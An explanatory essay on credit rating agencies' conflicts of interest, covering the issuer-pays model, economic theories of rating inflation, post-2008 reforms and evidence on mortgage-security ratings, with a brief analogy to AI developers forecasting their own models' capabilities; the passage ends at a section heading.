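# Credit rating agencies as conflicted forecasters: what mandatory performance disclosure and liability achieved after 2008, and what this means for AI developers' forecasts

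## How credit ratings work, who pays for them and why the law relied on them

A credit rating agency publishes letter grades for how likely a borrower, or a particular bond, is to pay in full and on time. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Companies, governments and banks that package loans into securities need the grades to sell their debt, and they usually pay the agencies for them. In the years before 2008 the agencies gave their top grade to large amounts of mortgage debt that later failed. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which made the agencies publish more about their track records and exposed them to more lawsuits.

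### The letter scale

S&P and Fitch grade long-term debt from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D, which means the borrower has already defaulted. Moody's equivalent scale is Aaa, Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B, Caa, Ca and C. S&P and Fitch divide most grades further with pluses and minuses, while Moody's uses numbers. The economist Lawrence White's *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (2013) puts the most important line on the scale between BBB- and BB+. Debt rated BBB- or higher is "investment grade", and anything lower is "speculative grade", or junk.

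Official definitions of credit ratings use words rather than numbers. In the current version from S&P Global Ratings (2025), an AAA borrower has an "extremely strong" capacity to pay. A BBB borrower's capacity is adequate but more likely to weaken in bad times. A CCC borrower will pay only if business and financial conditions are favourable.

Credit ratings mainly rank borrowers from least to most likely to default, and the agencies deliberately leave out percentages. S&P Global Ratings (2009) wrote in a guide to its own scale that ratings "are not measures of absolute default probability". Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2024) has nearly the same disclaimer. Moody's *Credit ratings* page also describes relative risk, but includes how much money a lender would lose in a default as well as the chance of one. A Baa from Moody's and a BBB from S&P are therefore not quite the same forecast,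 even though people in the market treat them as equivalent.

Default records show roughly how often companies with each letter rating have defaulted. The figures below come from S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), which covers the firm's corporate ratings from 1981 to 2024.

| Grade | Average share defaulting within one year | Average share defaulting within ten years | Lowest and highest one-year rate |
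|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.67% | 0.00% – 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.65% | 0.00% – 0.38% |
| A | 0.05% | 1.03% | 0.00% – 0.38% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 2.86% | 0.00% – 0.99% |
| BB | 0.56% | 10.44% | 0.00% – 4.24% |
| B | 2.93% | 22.02% | 0.25% – 13.84% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 50.43% | 0.00% – 49.46% |

The ratings rank companies well by default risk. Apart from a virtual tie between AAA and AA at ten years, each lower rating has a higher default rate. But the default rate for a given rating can vary widely from year to year. Of the companies S&P rated B, 0.25% defaulted in 2007 and 10.87% in 2009, so an investor who read B as "about 3% a year" would have greatly overestimated defaults in 2007 and greatly underestimated them in 2009.

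S&P judges its ratings mainly by how well they rank borrowers by risk of default. Its headline measure, the Gini ratio, compares the ratings' order with a perfect order in which every defaulter is at the bottom. A perfect score is 100%, and the one-year average since 1981 is about 83%. But a test of rank can miss rating inflation, meaning ratings higher than the agency's information justifies. If an agency relaxed its standards by the same amount for everybody, the order and the Gini ratio would barely change, but every buyer of its AAA bonds would carry more risk than before.

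Rating agencies don't treat their letter grades as purely relative, so the grades can be checked against actual defaults, at least over several business cycles. S&P Global Ratings intends a given grade to mean roughly the same creditworthiness for a Canadian mining company, a Wisconsin school district and a British mortgage security, and it ties the highest grades to an ability to survive extreme economic stress without defaulting. By S&P Global's own count, 0.34% of AAA companies defaulted within five years, compared with 3.49% of AAA securities in structured finance (bonds backed by pools of loans or other assets). The structured finance figure counts only one AAA security per deal, so the two rates aren't perfectly comparable, but that difference in counting is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

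### From the reader's bill to the borrower's

Ratings began as a publishing business. John Moody published the first public bond ratings, mostly on railroads, in 1909, and Poor's, Standard Statistics and Fitch had all followed by 1924. The agencies sold their ratings to investors in thick manuals.

Around 1970 the large agencies switched from charging investors to charging the issuer, the company or government whose debt they were grading. In a 2007 article on the industry, White gives a few reasons that appear to explain the change. One is that photocopiers made ratings cheap to copy, so each investor could wait for someone else to buy the manual. This free-rider problem left agencies unable to recover the cost of their research. Charging issuers avoids the problem because an issuer wants the rating on its own debt to be public and can't get that by copying someone else's manual. *Information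 Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) finds, in a formal model, that investor payment is efficient if it can overcome free-riding, and that otherwise too little information is produced. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad may also have made nervous investors demand more proof of credit quality, which issuers were then willing to buy.

White's remaining reason is that the agencies may have realized, belatedly, that issuers needed a rating. The law was a large part of why they needed one.

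Under the new model, the public got the rating free of charge, and subscribers paid only for the longer reports behind it. *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006* (2006), the Senate Banking Committee's report on the bill of that name, describes roughly how a large agency produced a rating. Analysts read the issuer's accounts, drafted a grade and visited its managers. A committee inside the agency then settled the grade, and the issuer checked the report for factual errors and confidential material. The issuer therefore supplied much of the information, saw the result early and paid for the rating. It could also ask several agencies for ratings and use the most favourable ones, a practice known as rating shopping. Investor-paid ratings survived on a small scale. In 2013 White counted only one federally recognised agency, Egan-Jones, that charged only subscribers.

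### How ratings got the force of law

Regulators relied on the agencies long before issuers paid them. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks in the United States, barred banks from holding bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. State insurance regulators later tied the capital an insurer must hold to the ratings of its bonds. Using ratings was a reasonable shortcut for supervisors who could not analyse thousands of bonds, but it meant that a bank could not buy a BB bond even if it thought the bond was perfectly safe.

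The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, took the idea further in 1975. Its net capital rule requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves and for clients, to keep a cushion against losses. To calculate that cushion, a firm subtracts a percentage of the value of each bond it owns, called a "haircut", and the SEC set a smaller haircut for investment-grade bonds. The SEC also had to specify whose ratings counted, because under a loosely worded rule a bogus firm could have sold AAA grades to anyone who paid. It created a new status, the nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO), and immediately gave it to Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

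Other rule-makers also relied on NRSRO ratings. Money market funds could buy only short-term debt in the two highest NRSRO categories. Bank regulators used ratings to set capital requirements. According to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, a bank holding ordinary mortgages had to fund 4% of their value with its own capital, but only 1.6% if it held privately issued mortgage securities rated AA or better. A bank investing $100 million therefore needed $1.6 million of capital instead of $4 million if it chose the rated securities, whatever it thought of the underlying loans.

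The status was hard to get because the SEC published no criteria for it, handled requests by staff letter, and required applicants to be nationally recognised already, which was difficult without the status. The SEC admitted four more firms up to 2000, but mergers brought the total back to three. The Senate Banking Committee found that by 2006 S&P and Moody's received about 80% of the industry's revenue and rated more than 99% of publicly traded debt and preferred stock in the United States.

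Regulated investors had to heed NRSRO ratings whether or not they believed them accurate, so issuers had to buy them. White concludes that strong sales were therefore no evidence that anybody found the ratings good. The large agencies rated the energy company Enron investment grade until a few days before it filed for bankruptcy in 2001, yet they kept their position in the market.

Regulation wasn't the only reason investors relied on ratings, though. The agencies had a decent reputation from decades of grading companies and governments, and according to the Mercatus Center history, unregulated buyers also trusted the grades on mortgage securities.

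### A mortgage security with numbers

A residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS) is a bond paid from a pool of home loans. Take an invented pool of 500 loans of $200,000 each, $100 million in all. A bank sells claims on the pool in three slices, or tranches:

- a senior tranche of $80 million, rated AAA
- a mezzanine tranche of $15 million, rated BBB
- a junior tranche of $5 million, unrated

A pool of risky loans can yield a bond that deserves a AAA rating because the junior tranche absorbs losses first, followed by the mezzanine tranche. If 40 borrowers default and each foreclosed house recovers half of its loan, the pool loses $4 million. The junior tranche absorbs all of it, and the other investors are repaid in full. If 100 borrowers default on the same terms, the pool loses $10 million, which wipes out the junior tranche and costs the mezzanine tranche $5 million, a third of its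 value. The senior holders lose money only if the pool loses more than $20 million, which at 50% recovery would take more than 200 defaults out of 500.

Safer tranches pay lower interest, so the bank earns more if the AAA tranche is bigger. Whether $80 million or $85 million of this pool qualifies as AAA depends on the agency's forecast of losses. The bank chooses the agency, and the more favorable forecast would let it fund another $5 million at the lower AAA rate.

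The BBB slices are harder to sell. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a security paid from a pool of other debts, and before 2008 those debts were often BBB slices like these. Suppose a CDO buys the mezzanine tranches of 20 pools like this one, for $300 million in total, and divides them into a $225 million senior tranche rated AAA, a $45 million middle tranche and a $30 million bottom tranche. If two of the 20 mezzanine tranches are wiped out and the other 18 are repaid in full, the CDO loses $30 million. Its bottom tranche absorbs the whole loss, and the AAA holders lose nothing.

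Now let house prices fall across the country, so that all 20 pools do badly together.

| Loss in every pool | Mezzanine tranche of each RMBS loses | AAA tranche of each RMBS loses | AAA tranche of the CDO loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| 15% | 67% | 0% | 56% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

If the mortgage pools lose 20%, the AAA mortgage tranches still lose nothing, but the AAA tranche of the CDO is worthless. That CDO tranche starts to lose money once pool losses pass 8.75%, so an agency that forecast 8% when the actual loss was 20% would have been right about the AAA mortgage tranches and wrong about the CDO's. The CDO's rating also depends on a forecast of how far the pools will suffer losses at the same time. Real deals had more tranches and extra cushions, such as spare interest income, but losses moved through them in the same way.

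### The law from 2006 to 2014

Four dates mark out the reforms.

- September 2006: President Bush signs the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act, passed in the long aftermath of Enron. Agencies can now register as NRSROs through an open procedure and must file performance statistics. The Act forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.
- 2007–2008: Defaults on subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit, rise steeply. The three large agencies downgrade mortgage securities and CDOs in great numbers, and the financial crisis follows.
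- July 2010: The Dodd-Frank Act becomes law, with wider disclosure, more exposure to lawsuits and a new SEC office to examine every NRSRO each year.
- August 2014: The SEC adopts the final rules that put most of the disclosure provisions into effect.

Dodd-Frank also told the SEC to take ratings out of its own rules. White prefers this remedy to closer supervision of the agencies. Banks and funds would choose their own advisers and answer to their regulators for the choice. This is hard to put into practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at earlier SEC proposals to drop ratings from the net capital and money market rules. Examiners can look up a rating, crude as it is, but GAO's *Action Needed to Improve Rating Agency Registration Program and Performance-Related Disclosures* (2010) raised doubts about how they would check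 compliance with the substitute standards, and whether the SEC had staff with the skills to do it.

A similar arrangement is now appearing in AI policy. Some rules and company safety policies attach duties, such as tighter security or extra testing, to what a model is expected to be able to do. The developer usually makes that forecast, often before the model is trained or fully tested, because it has the data and the staff. If it predicts modest abilities, it has fewer duties. Rating agencies want to keep their customers, but they at least grade someone else's debt. Congress tried to keep the agencies honest through published track records and the threat of lawsuits. Whether either can keep AI developers honest is an open question.

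## What economic theory predicts when the forecaster is paid by the party being judged

Rating agencies usually answer the complaint that borrowers pay them by arguing that an agency that sold bad ratings would soon lose its business. S&P told the SEC in 2002 that the value of its ratings business was "wholly dependent on continued market confidence". Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) quote that line in *The Credit Ratings Game* and work out when the argument would hold. Other economists have studied the same question with different assumptions about how honest the agencies are and how much investors understand, and they disagree about when the conflict of interest starts to distort ratings.

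### Today's fee against tomorrow's income

The simplest version of the model from Bolton and colleagues has one issuer, one agency and many investors. The investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p. The agency privately assesses the investment and is right with probability e. It then offers the issuer a rating of "good" or "bad", and the issuer decides whether to buy it. The issuer won't pay for a "bad" rating, so the agency earns its fee, F, only when it offers a "good" one.

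Suppose the agency concludes that the investment is bad. If it admits this, it gets no fee but keeps its future profits, L. If it offers a "good" rating anyway, it collects F, but the investment then defaults with probability e × p. After a default, investors work out that the agency lied and ignore it from then on. The agency therefore inflates the rating when

F > e × p × L

The agency inflates a rating when today's fee exceeds the chance of exposure times the future income it would lose. If e is 90%, p is 20% and L is $10 million, the expected loss from inflating is 0.9 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $1.8 million. The agency would therefore inflate the rating for a $2 million fee but not for a $1 million fee.

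How much an issuer will pay for an inflated rating depends on how many investors take ratings at face value. These trusting investors might be fund managers whose pay barely depends on results, or managers whom regulation requires to hold highly rated debt. Sophisticated investors ignore a rating that the agency would give to anybody. Suppose an issuer could make $10 million by selling to everybody without a rating, and $14 million with a top rating if every investor were trusting. If 80% are trusting, the rated sale brings in $11.2 million, so the issuer will pay at most $1.2 million for an inflated rating. If 90% are trusting, it will pay up to $2.6 million. An agency with $1.8 million at risk would therefore inflate the rating only if more than about 84% of investors were trusting.

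Booms make rating inflation more likely because investors do less checking and fewer bad investments default. If p falls from 20% to 5%, the expected loss from lying falls from $1.8 million to $450,000, so a fee of $1.2 million now makes lying profitable. In a 2010 revision, Bolton and colleagues add that an agency is more tempted to inflate ratings for large issuers and repeat customers, since more fees depend on each decision.

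The model assumes that after a default investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake, which Bolton and colleagues themselves call "somewhat extreme". This assumption overstates how much reputation deters lying. If investors could tell in only one default out of three, the expected loss in the first example would drop from $1.8 million to $600,000.

An agency is tempted to inflate ratings when it earns more for a "good" rating than for a "bad" one. If the issuer pays the same fee in advance whatever the result, the agency has no reason to lie. Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the three large agencies to agree to a plan along these lines. Bolton and colleagues find that such a plan removes the incentive to inflate ratings but still lets the issuer ask several agencies and publish only the best rating. They would therefore also require every rating an agency produces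 to be published. They would want oversight of rating methods too, because an agency that has already been paid has less reason to do careful work.

### Honest agencies, inflated ratings

Rating shopping can inflate published ratings even if no agency lies. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, assume each agency gives an honest estimate that is right on average but contains random error. The issuer can see two private "shadow" ratings before deciding which to publish.

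Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a bond one notch too high or one notch too low. An issuer that asks one agency and publishes its rating gets an accurate rating on average. An issuer that asks two agencies and publishes the higher rating gets one that is a notch too high three times out of four, and a notch too low only when both agencies err downwards. The published rating is therefore half a notch too high on average. Asking three agencies raises the average error to three quarters of a notch. If the bond is harder to judge and each agency errs by three notches, asking just two agencies produces an average error of a notch and a half.

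An issuer with two ratings may publish both, because investors dislike uncertainty and a second opinion that roughly agrees with the first can raise the price. Skreta and Veldkamp find that hiding the lower rating is more profitable when the two are far enough apart, which happens more often with complex securities. They use this to explain why bias emerged when it did. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s without much sign of bias, but sales of structured-finance CDOs grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. Ratings shopping also gives issuers a reason to make securities more complex, since wider disagreement means a better top rating to choose. But if ratings become noisy enough, investors ignore them, issuers stop buying them and the bias disappears.

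The argument depends on investors not correcting for the selection. If they assumed every missing rating was bad, issuers would have to publish all their ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that investors didn't correct for it because they had learned from a long history of simple bonds and needed years of results from the new securities to notice the change. That seems plausible for 2004 but much less so after 2008.

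More competition makes ratings shopping worse, or at best leaves it unchanged, because issuers have more ratings to choose from. Compulsory publication of all ratings would stop it in theory, but an agency can give informal advice before any rating exists, and an issuer can alter the security slightly so that the old rating no longer applies. Shopping also makes track records harder to interpret. An agency's published ratings could have more defaults than the grades implied even if its analysts never deliberately inflated a grade, because the record omits the ratings that issuers rejected.

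### How much a reputation is worth

Bolton and colleagues treat L as a fixed sum. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) lets the reputation rise and fall with the agency's own behaviour, and finds that it can move in cycles. The agency rates accurately until investors trust it, then exploits that trust by selling inflated ratings. Its incentive to be honest is weaker when more of its business comes from complex products, because it has less steady income from ordinary company ratings to lose in a scandal. If complex securities supply most of its income, a few years of inflated ratings may earn more than the reputation is worth. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006 as the structured-finance business grew.

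Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, also let reputation develop inside the model and also find that ratings are less accurate in booms. The effect is stronger when a boom is more likely to be followed by a slump. This makes sense in terms of F and L, because an agency that expects a slump next year has high fees today and little future income to protect.

For reputation to keep an agency honest, somebody must also be able to check its ratings. In a 2012 working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Mahmoud Elamin finds that an agency never reveals what it knows if nobody can verify its ratings, but that a patient enough agency tells the whole truth if there is any chance, however small, that investors can verify them. Patience means how much the agency values later income. For example, a stream of $1 million a year is worth $20 million to a firm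 that discounts the future at 5% a year, but only $5 million to one that discounts it at 20%. If lying carries a 10% chance of exposure, and exposure would end that income, the expected loss is $2 million for the patient firm and $500,000 for the impatient one, so a fee of $1 million would tempt only the impatient firm to lie.

Compulsory performance statistics should raise the chance of exposure. They also score the forecaster's accuracy, but a score has limits when the forecaster cares about something else too. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) models a forecaster who is scored for accuracy but also has a stake in the decision someone else bases on the forecast, and who maximises the combined payoff.

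Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster who misreports a probability loses, on average, the square of the gap between the reported and believed probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes that a bond has an 85% chance of repayment, but buyers insist on 90%. Reporting 90% would lose the forecaster 0.05², or 0.0025 points, on average. If the sale is worth 0.01 points to the forecaster, exaggerating is worthwhile. A forecaster who believed 75% would lose 0.0225 points by reporting 90%, and would do better to be honest. Scores of this kind therefore deter large exaggerations but not small ones, which matter a good deal when a bond sits just below investment grade.

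### When regulation makes the label valuable

None of this explains why investors would want a rating they know is inflated. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2010) attributes this demand to regulatory relief. A bank that can hold less capital against AAA securities will pay extra for them even if it knows the rating is worthless as a forecast.

In a simplified example with invented figures, an agency has 100 issues to rate, of which 40 are sound. Research costs $100,000 per issue. An honest top rating is worth $500,000 to each sound issuer because it informs investors, and the agency can charge that much. The agency takes in $20 million, spends $10 million on research and keeps $10 million. If it skipped the research and gave every issue a top rating, investors would learn nothing from the ratings, so the agency would earn nothing.

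If regulation adds a fixed $100,000 in value to every top rating, whatever the research behind it, the honest agency makes $14 million and the rubber-stamper $10 million. At $200,000, the honest agency makes $18 million and the rubber-stamper $20 million. Rubber-stamping becomes more profitable above about $167,000. If research costs $150,000 per issue instead, that threshold falls to about $83,000, so the agency stops doing research sooner on securities that are hard to analyse.

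Opp and colleagues find a threshold of this sort. The issuer-pays model can produce useful ratings below it, but above it the agency stops gathering information and sells regulatory relief. *The Rules of the Rating Game* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2018) applies this to Dodd-Frank. Taking ratings out of regulation should generally make them more informative, but the improvement may not reach securities that are expensive to research, and some of their ratings could get worse.

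Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* likewise emphasizes regulation and defends the issuer-pays model more firmly. In its model, reputation keeps ratings sound, although some distortion remains because issuers can hide ratings they dislike. This is hard to reconcile with Mathis and colleagues. The disagreement matters for policy because, if regulation caused most of the inflation, changing who pays would do little to reduce it.

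### Penalties for optimism

In several of these models, agencies inflate ratings because they have too little to lose from being optimistic. The obvious remedy is to penalize optimism through lawsuits or fines. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) cites a warning from Goel and Thakor (2011) that such penalties fall mainly on ratings that prove too optimistic. An agency can expect legal trouble if it gives an investment-grade rating to a company that then defaults, but it is rarely sued for giving a junk rating to a company that survives.

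Suppose a forecaster's penalty is 9 for a missed failure and 1 for a needless alarm, and let q be the probability of failure. The average penalty is 9q for staying silent and 1 − q for sounding the alarm. These are equal at q = 10%, so a forecaster minimising its own penalties sounds the alarm whenever q is higher. Near that cut-off, about nine in ten alarms will prove needless, even though the forecaster is acting sensibly given its penalties.

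In general the cut-off is the cost of a needless alarm divided by the sum of the two costs.

| Cost of a missed failure | Cost of a needless alarm | Sounds the alarm above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99 | 1 | 1% |

An issuer-pays agency with little fear of lawsuits looks like the top row. A harsh rating may lose it a client, so a needless alarm is expensive, while a missed failure costs it little. Raising liability lowers the cut-off. A modest increase would correct the bias towards optimism, but a large one would create a bias towards alarm.

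A cut-off as low as 10% is right for investors if a missed failure costs them nine times as much as a false alarm. The agency's cut-off becomes a problem when its penalties for these errors are out of proportion to the harm they cause investors.

Penalties can also make the agency work harder, as Congress hoped. Suppose one borrower in ten fails and the agency has no other information. If a missed failure and a false alarm each cost it 1, its best policy is never to warn, at an average cost of 0.1 per borrower, so perfect research is worth 0.1 to it. If a missed failure costs 9 and a false alarm still costs 1, perfect research is worth 0.9. Raising the penalty for a missed failure further, to 99, adds nothing, because the agency can warn about every borrower at an average cost of 0.9, and perfect research would save it no more than that. Imperfect research may be worth nothing, because if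 it can't bring any borrower's estimated risk below 2%, the agency will still warn about all of them. Penalising both errors at 99 would make perfect research worth 9.9 and keep the cut-off for warning at an estimated risk of 50%, but somebody would have to sue over false alarms.

### Advice that listeners discount

A forecaster can distort its advice to protect its reputation even when it faces no fine. Dimitrov and colleagues borrow this idea from a 2001 paper by the economist Stephen Morris. In his example, a social scientist advises a policy maker on race-based affirmative action. The adviser may have good evidence that the policy would not work, but a racist adviser would also oppose it. To avoid looking racist, the adviser recommends the policy whatever the evidence. The policy maker understands this and so learns nothing from the recommendation.

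After a scandal, a low grade can be safer for a rating agency's reputation even when the agency has sound reasons to think well of the borrower, because an agency that sells inflated ratings would also give that borrower a high grade.

Suppose 10 borrowers out of 100 are going to fail. A confident agency downgrades 8 of those 10 and 5 of the other 90. A borrower it downgrades has a 62% chance of failing (8 out of 13), so the borrower's bonds should fall sharply after a downgrade. A frightened agency downgrades 9 of the 10 and 31 of the other 90. It misses one failure instead of two, but a borrower it downgrades has only a 23% chance of failing (9 out of 40), so investors who know this will react less. Borrowers it doesn't downgrade have a failure rate of 1.7%, compared with 2.3% for the confident agency, so investors have no reason to discount its good news.

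### What the data can test

Almost all of these models predict that ratings were too high before the reforms, at least for complex securities in a boom, so evidence that ratings were too high would not show which model is right. It would not even prove a conflict of interest. House prices fell across the whole country at once, and Skreta and Veldkamp concede that the agencies may have made honest errors in the same direction.

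More detailed records could show which explanation best accounts for the inflated ratings. If ratings shopping was the main cause, the ratings that issuers rejected should be lower than those they published, and all the ratings together should be about right on average. If fees were the main cause, agencies should have favoured their biggest customers. If regulation was the main cause, inflation should be worst where a better grade most reduced the capital investors had to hold, and the investors needn't have been fooled.

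Biased ratings can still carry information. In the model in *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments* (Goldstein and Huang, 2020), lenders know that the agency inflates its ratings but still learn from them. The damage comes from weak firms that use a high rating to borrow and then invest in risky projects that are unlikely to succeed. Testing for inflation therefore requires default records, whereas tests for information usually measure how far prices move when a rating changes.

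Dimitrov and colleagues compare two predictions for the period after 2010. Under their "disciplining" hypothesis, the threat of penalties makes agencies work harder, and ratings become more accurate and informative. Under their "reputation" hypothesis, ratings fall, false warnings increase and downgrades become less informative to investors. Researchers have since tested both hypotheses on corporate bonds. Lower ratings alone don't show which hypothesis is right, because an agency correcting previously inflated ratings would also lower them.

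The number of false warnings is also hard to interpret. In this research, a false warning is any speculative-grade rating on debt that doesn't default within a year. Only about 3% of companies rated B default in an average year, so about 97% of B ratings count as false warnings even when the ratings are accurate. An increase in false warnings might mean that agencies had become too cautious, or just that more speculative-grade companies had survived.

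The timing of Dodd-Frank makes its effect even harder to measure. Congress passed it just after a deep recession, and the models of Bolton and colleagues and of Bar-Isaac and Shapiro predict less rating inflation in a recession even if the law doesn't change. A study that compares ratings from 2006 with ratings from 2012 therefore has to separate the effect of the Act from the effect of the recession.

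## How far the ratings of mortgage securities missed

Moody's gave its top rating to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them, according to *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides* (Angelides, 2010). Angelides chaired the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to investigate the crash. A downgrade can be as small as one notch, so the 83% doesn't show how far the ratings fell.

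Levin (2010) reported in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* that 93% of subprime RMBS issued in 2006 and originally rated AAA had fallen to junk by 8 February 2010, a drop of at least ten notches. The share was 91% for those issued in 2007, and 97% for securities backed by option ARMs, mortgages that let borrowers pay so little each month that the debt grew. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which Levin chaired, took these figures from the analytics firm BlackRock Solutions.

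According to Levin, AAA investments had historically carried an expected loss of less than 0.05%, and BBB investments less than 1%. A downgrade is a revision of the agency's own forecast, not a default. Going by S&P's ten-year default rates for companies, an agency that downgraded a bond from AAA to BB now thought default was about fifteen times as likely.

CDO ratings could fail within months. In April 2007 Moody's and S&P both gave AAA ratings to the top four tranches of Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1. Six months later both agencies downgraded the security, and it then collapsed. By Levin's count, S&P downgraded 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDO securities on 30 January 2008 alone.

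Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 Moody's downgrades across all structured finance in 2007 and 2008. Nearly a third of the downgraded tranches had been AAA. More than half of all the structured securities Moody's rated were AAA, so a AAA tranche was still less likely to be downgraded than a lower-rated one.

The agencies told investors that their ratings were comparable across all types of debt, instead of warning them that AAA meant less on a mortgage bond than on a company. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) quotes statements to this effect from Moody's in 2004 and S&P in 2007. The tenfold gap between AAA securities and AAA companies in S&P's later default counts is hard to reconcile with that claim.

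### Ratings through the housing boom

Ashcraft and colleagues asked whether the agencies' standards had slipped before the crash, or whether the standards had held steady and the shock was extraordinary. They assembled 3,144 deals issued between 2001 and 2007, containing about 60,000 securities and 12.1 million loans. The loans were subprime or Alt-A. Alt-A borrowers had better credit scores than subprime borrowers but often gave little proof of income. The sample covers nearly 90% of such deals from those years, but it excludes deals backed by loans whose balance could grow, so it misses some of the worst performers.

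They measure a rating's generosity by subordination, the share of a deal that ranks below a given grade and absorbs losses first. In the invented $100 million pool described earlier, $20 million of junior and mezzanine debt sits below the AAA tranche, so subordination is 20%. For the same loans, less subordination means a more generous rating. The average subprime deal had 82.4% of its debt rated AAA, and the average Alt-A deal had 93.1%.

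Whether a cushion is thick enough depends on how risky the loans are, and anyone judging that risk after 2008 has the benefit of hindsight. Ashcraft and colleagues tried to remove hindsight by fitting a simple statistical model separately for each half-year of deals, using only data from at least three months before the half-year began. The model for the first half of 2006, for example, used no data from after September 2005. It predicts which loans will be at least 90 days behind, in foreclosure or prepaid at a loss a year after origination, using facts such as the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and recent growth in local house prices. The agencies already used all the main variables in their own models.

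The cushions in subprime deals grew between 2001 and the end of 2004, then stayed roughly level until mid-2007. This partly supports the agencies' defence. Michael Kanef, a Moody's managing director, told the Senate in 2007 that the firm had raised its loss forecasts and required cushions on subprime pools by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. But the loans in new deals became much riskier from early 2005. After adjusting for risk, Ashcraft and colleagues find that ratings became stricter up to 2004 and then looser until mid-2007.

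A constant cushion can hide a decline in rating standards. Suppose a pool has a 20% cushion and an expected loss of 5%, so the cushion could absorb four times the expected loss. If the next pool has the same cushion but an expected loss of 8%, the cushion could absorb only two and a half times the expected loss, yet the same share of the pool is rated AAA.

Ashcraft and colleagues also compared deals issued in the same quarter. Deals with thicker cushions generally turned out to have worse loans, so the agencies were telling riskier pools from safer ones, but they didn't adjust the cushions enough. Among deals with similar cushions, those that the simple model had marked as riskier did worse, and so did those with many "low-doc" loans, for which borrowers had only stated their income. This was true for missed payments, defaults, losses and downgrades.

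The agencies had this information when they set the ratings, and a cruder model than theirs could use it. A national fall in house prices affects every deal issued in a given quarter, so it can't easily explain the differences between them. It might hurt weak borrowers more than strong ones, which would explain some of the gap for 2006 and 2007. But Ashcraft and colleagues found the same underperformance in each year's deals from 2001 onwards, including deals the crisis barely touched. It was already visible in data published before the crisis began, and the agencies had several years to notice it.

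Ratings were loosest in the busiest years, when about 250 deals came to market each quarter. That fits the prediction by Bolton and colleagues and by Mathis and colleagues that standards fall when fees are high relative to the value of a reputation. The result for low-documentation loans fits Skreta and Veldkamp's prediction that ratings inflation grows with complexity. But Ashcraft and colleagues call their results "not conclusive" about incentives. Even without a conflict of interest, an overworked agency might have rated deals less carefully in 2005, and an analyst might have trusted borrowers' stated incomes too much.

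### Large issuers and adjusted models

If agencies inflated ratings to win business, their biggest customers should have received the most generous ones. He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, tested this with the prices of mortgage securities. Between 2004 and 2006, investors demanded a higher initial yield on tranches from large issuers than on similar tranches with the same rating from small issuers, both for AAA tranches and for lower-rated ones. Prices of the large issuers' securities later fell further than those of the small issuers' securities.

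HousingWire reported the difference as about 10% of the yield spread, which is the extra interest a bond pays over a safe benchmark. On a spread of one percentage point, that would be a tenth of a point. Investors apparently suspected that large issuers' AAA ratings were worth slightly less, but the steeper fall in prices suggests they didn't demand nearly enough extra interest.

Favouritism could explain this result, but so could loan quality. Ashcraft and colleagues point out that He and colleagues, in a 2009 version of their work, couldn't control for each deal's structure or underlying mortgages. Large issuers may have bought worse loans. In that case, the ratings would still have been too high, but because the agencies misjudged the loans, not because they favoured a customer.

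More direct evidence of leniency comes from CDOs. Griffin and Tang, in a 2009 paper that Ashcraft and colleagues summarise, compared an agency's published CDO ratings with the output of its own internal model. The published ratings were more favourable and less accurate than the model's results, which suggests that analysts had made the results worse by adjusting them by hand. A general failure to foresee the housing crash can't explain the difference, because the model's results reflected the same view of the housing market and were still more accurate.

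Analysts can properly adjust a model's output for things it leaves out, such as how well a company collects payments on its loans, and agencies expect them to. But if the analysts had been adding useful knowledge, their adjustments should have improved the ratings on average. They may instead have been pleasing issuers, or been overconfident.

There is also evidence of rating shopping. According to Ashcraft and colleagues, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that agencies downgraded CDO securities more often when only one agency had rated them. This pattern would appear if issuers asked several agencies and found only one willing to give the grade they wanted, even if that agency was honest.

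*Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011), a follow-up from the same New York Fed team, examined how much investors relied on ratings. Differences in ratings that the loans and deal structure couldn't explain strongly affected prices but were much weaker predictors of defaults. The evidence was preliminary, but it suggests that investors gave ratings more weight than their accuracy justified.

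### How a wrong correlation can ruin a AAA rating

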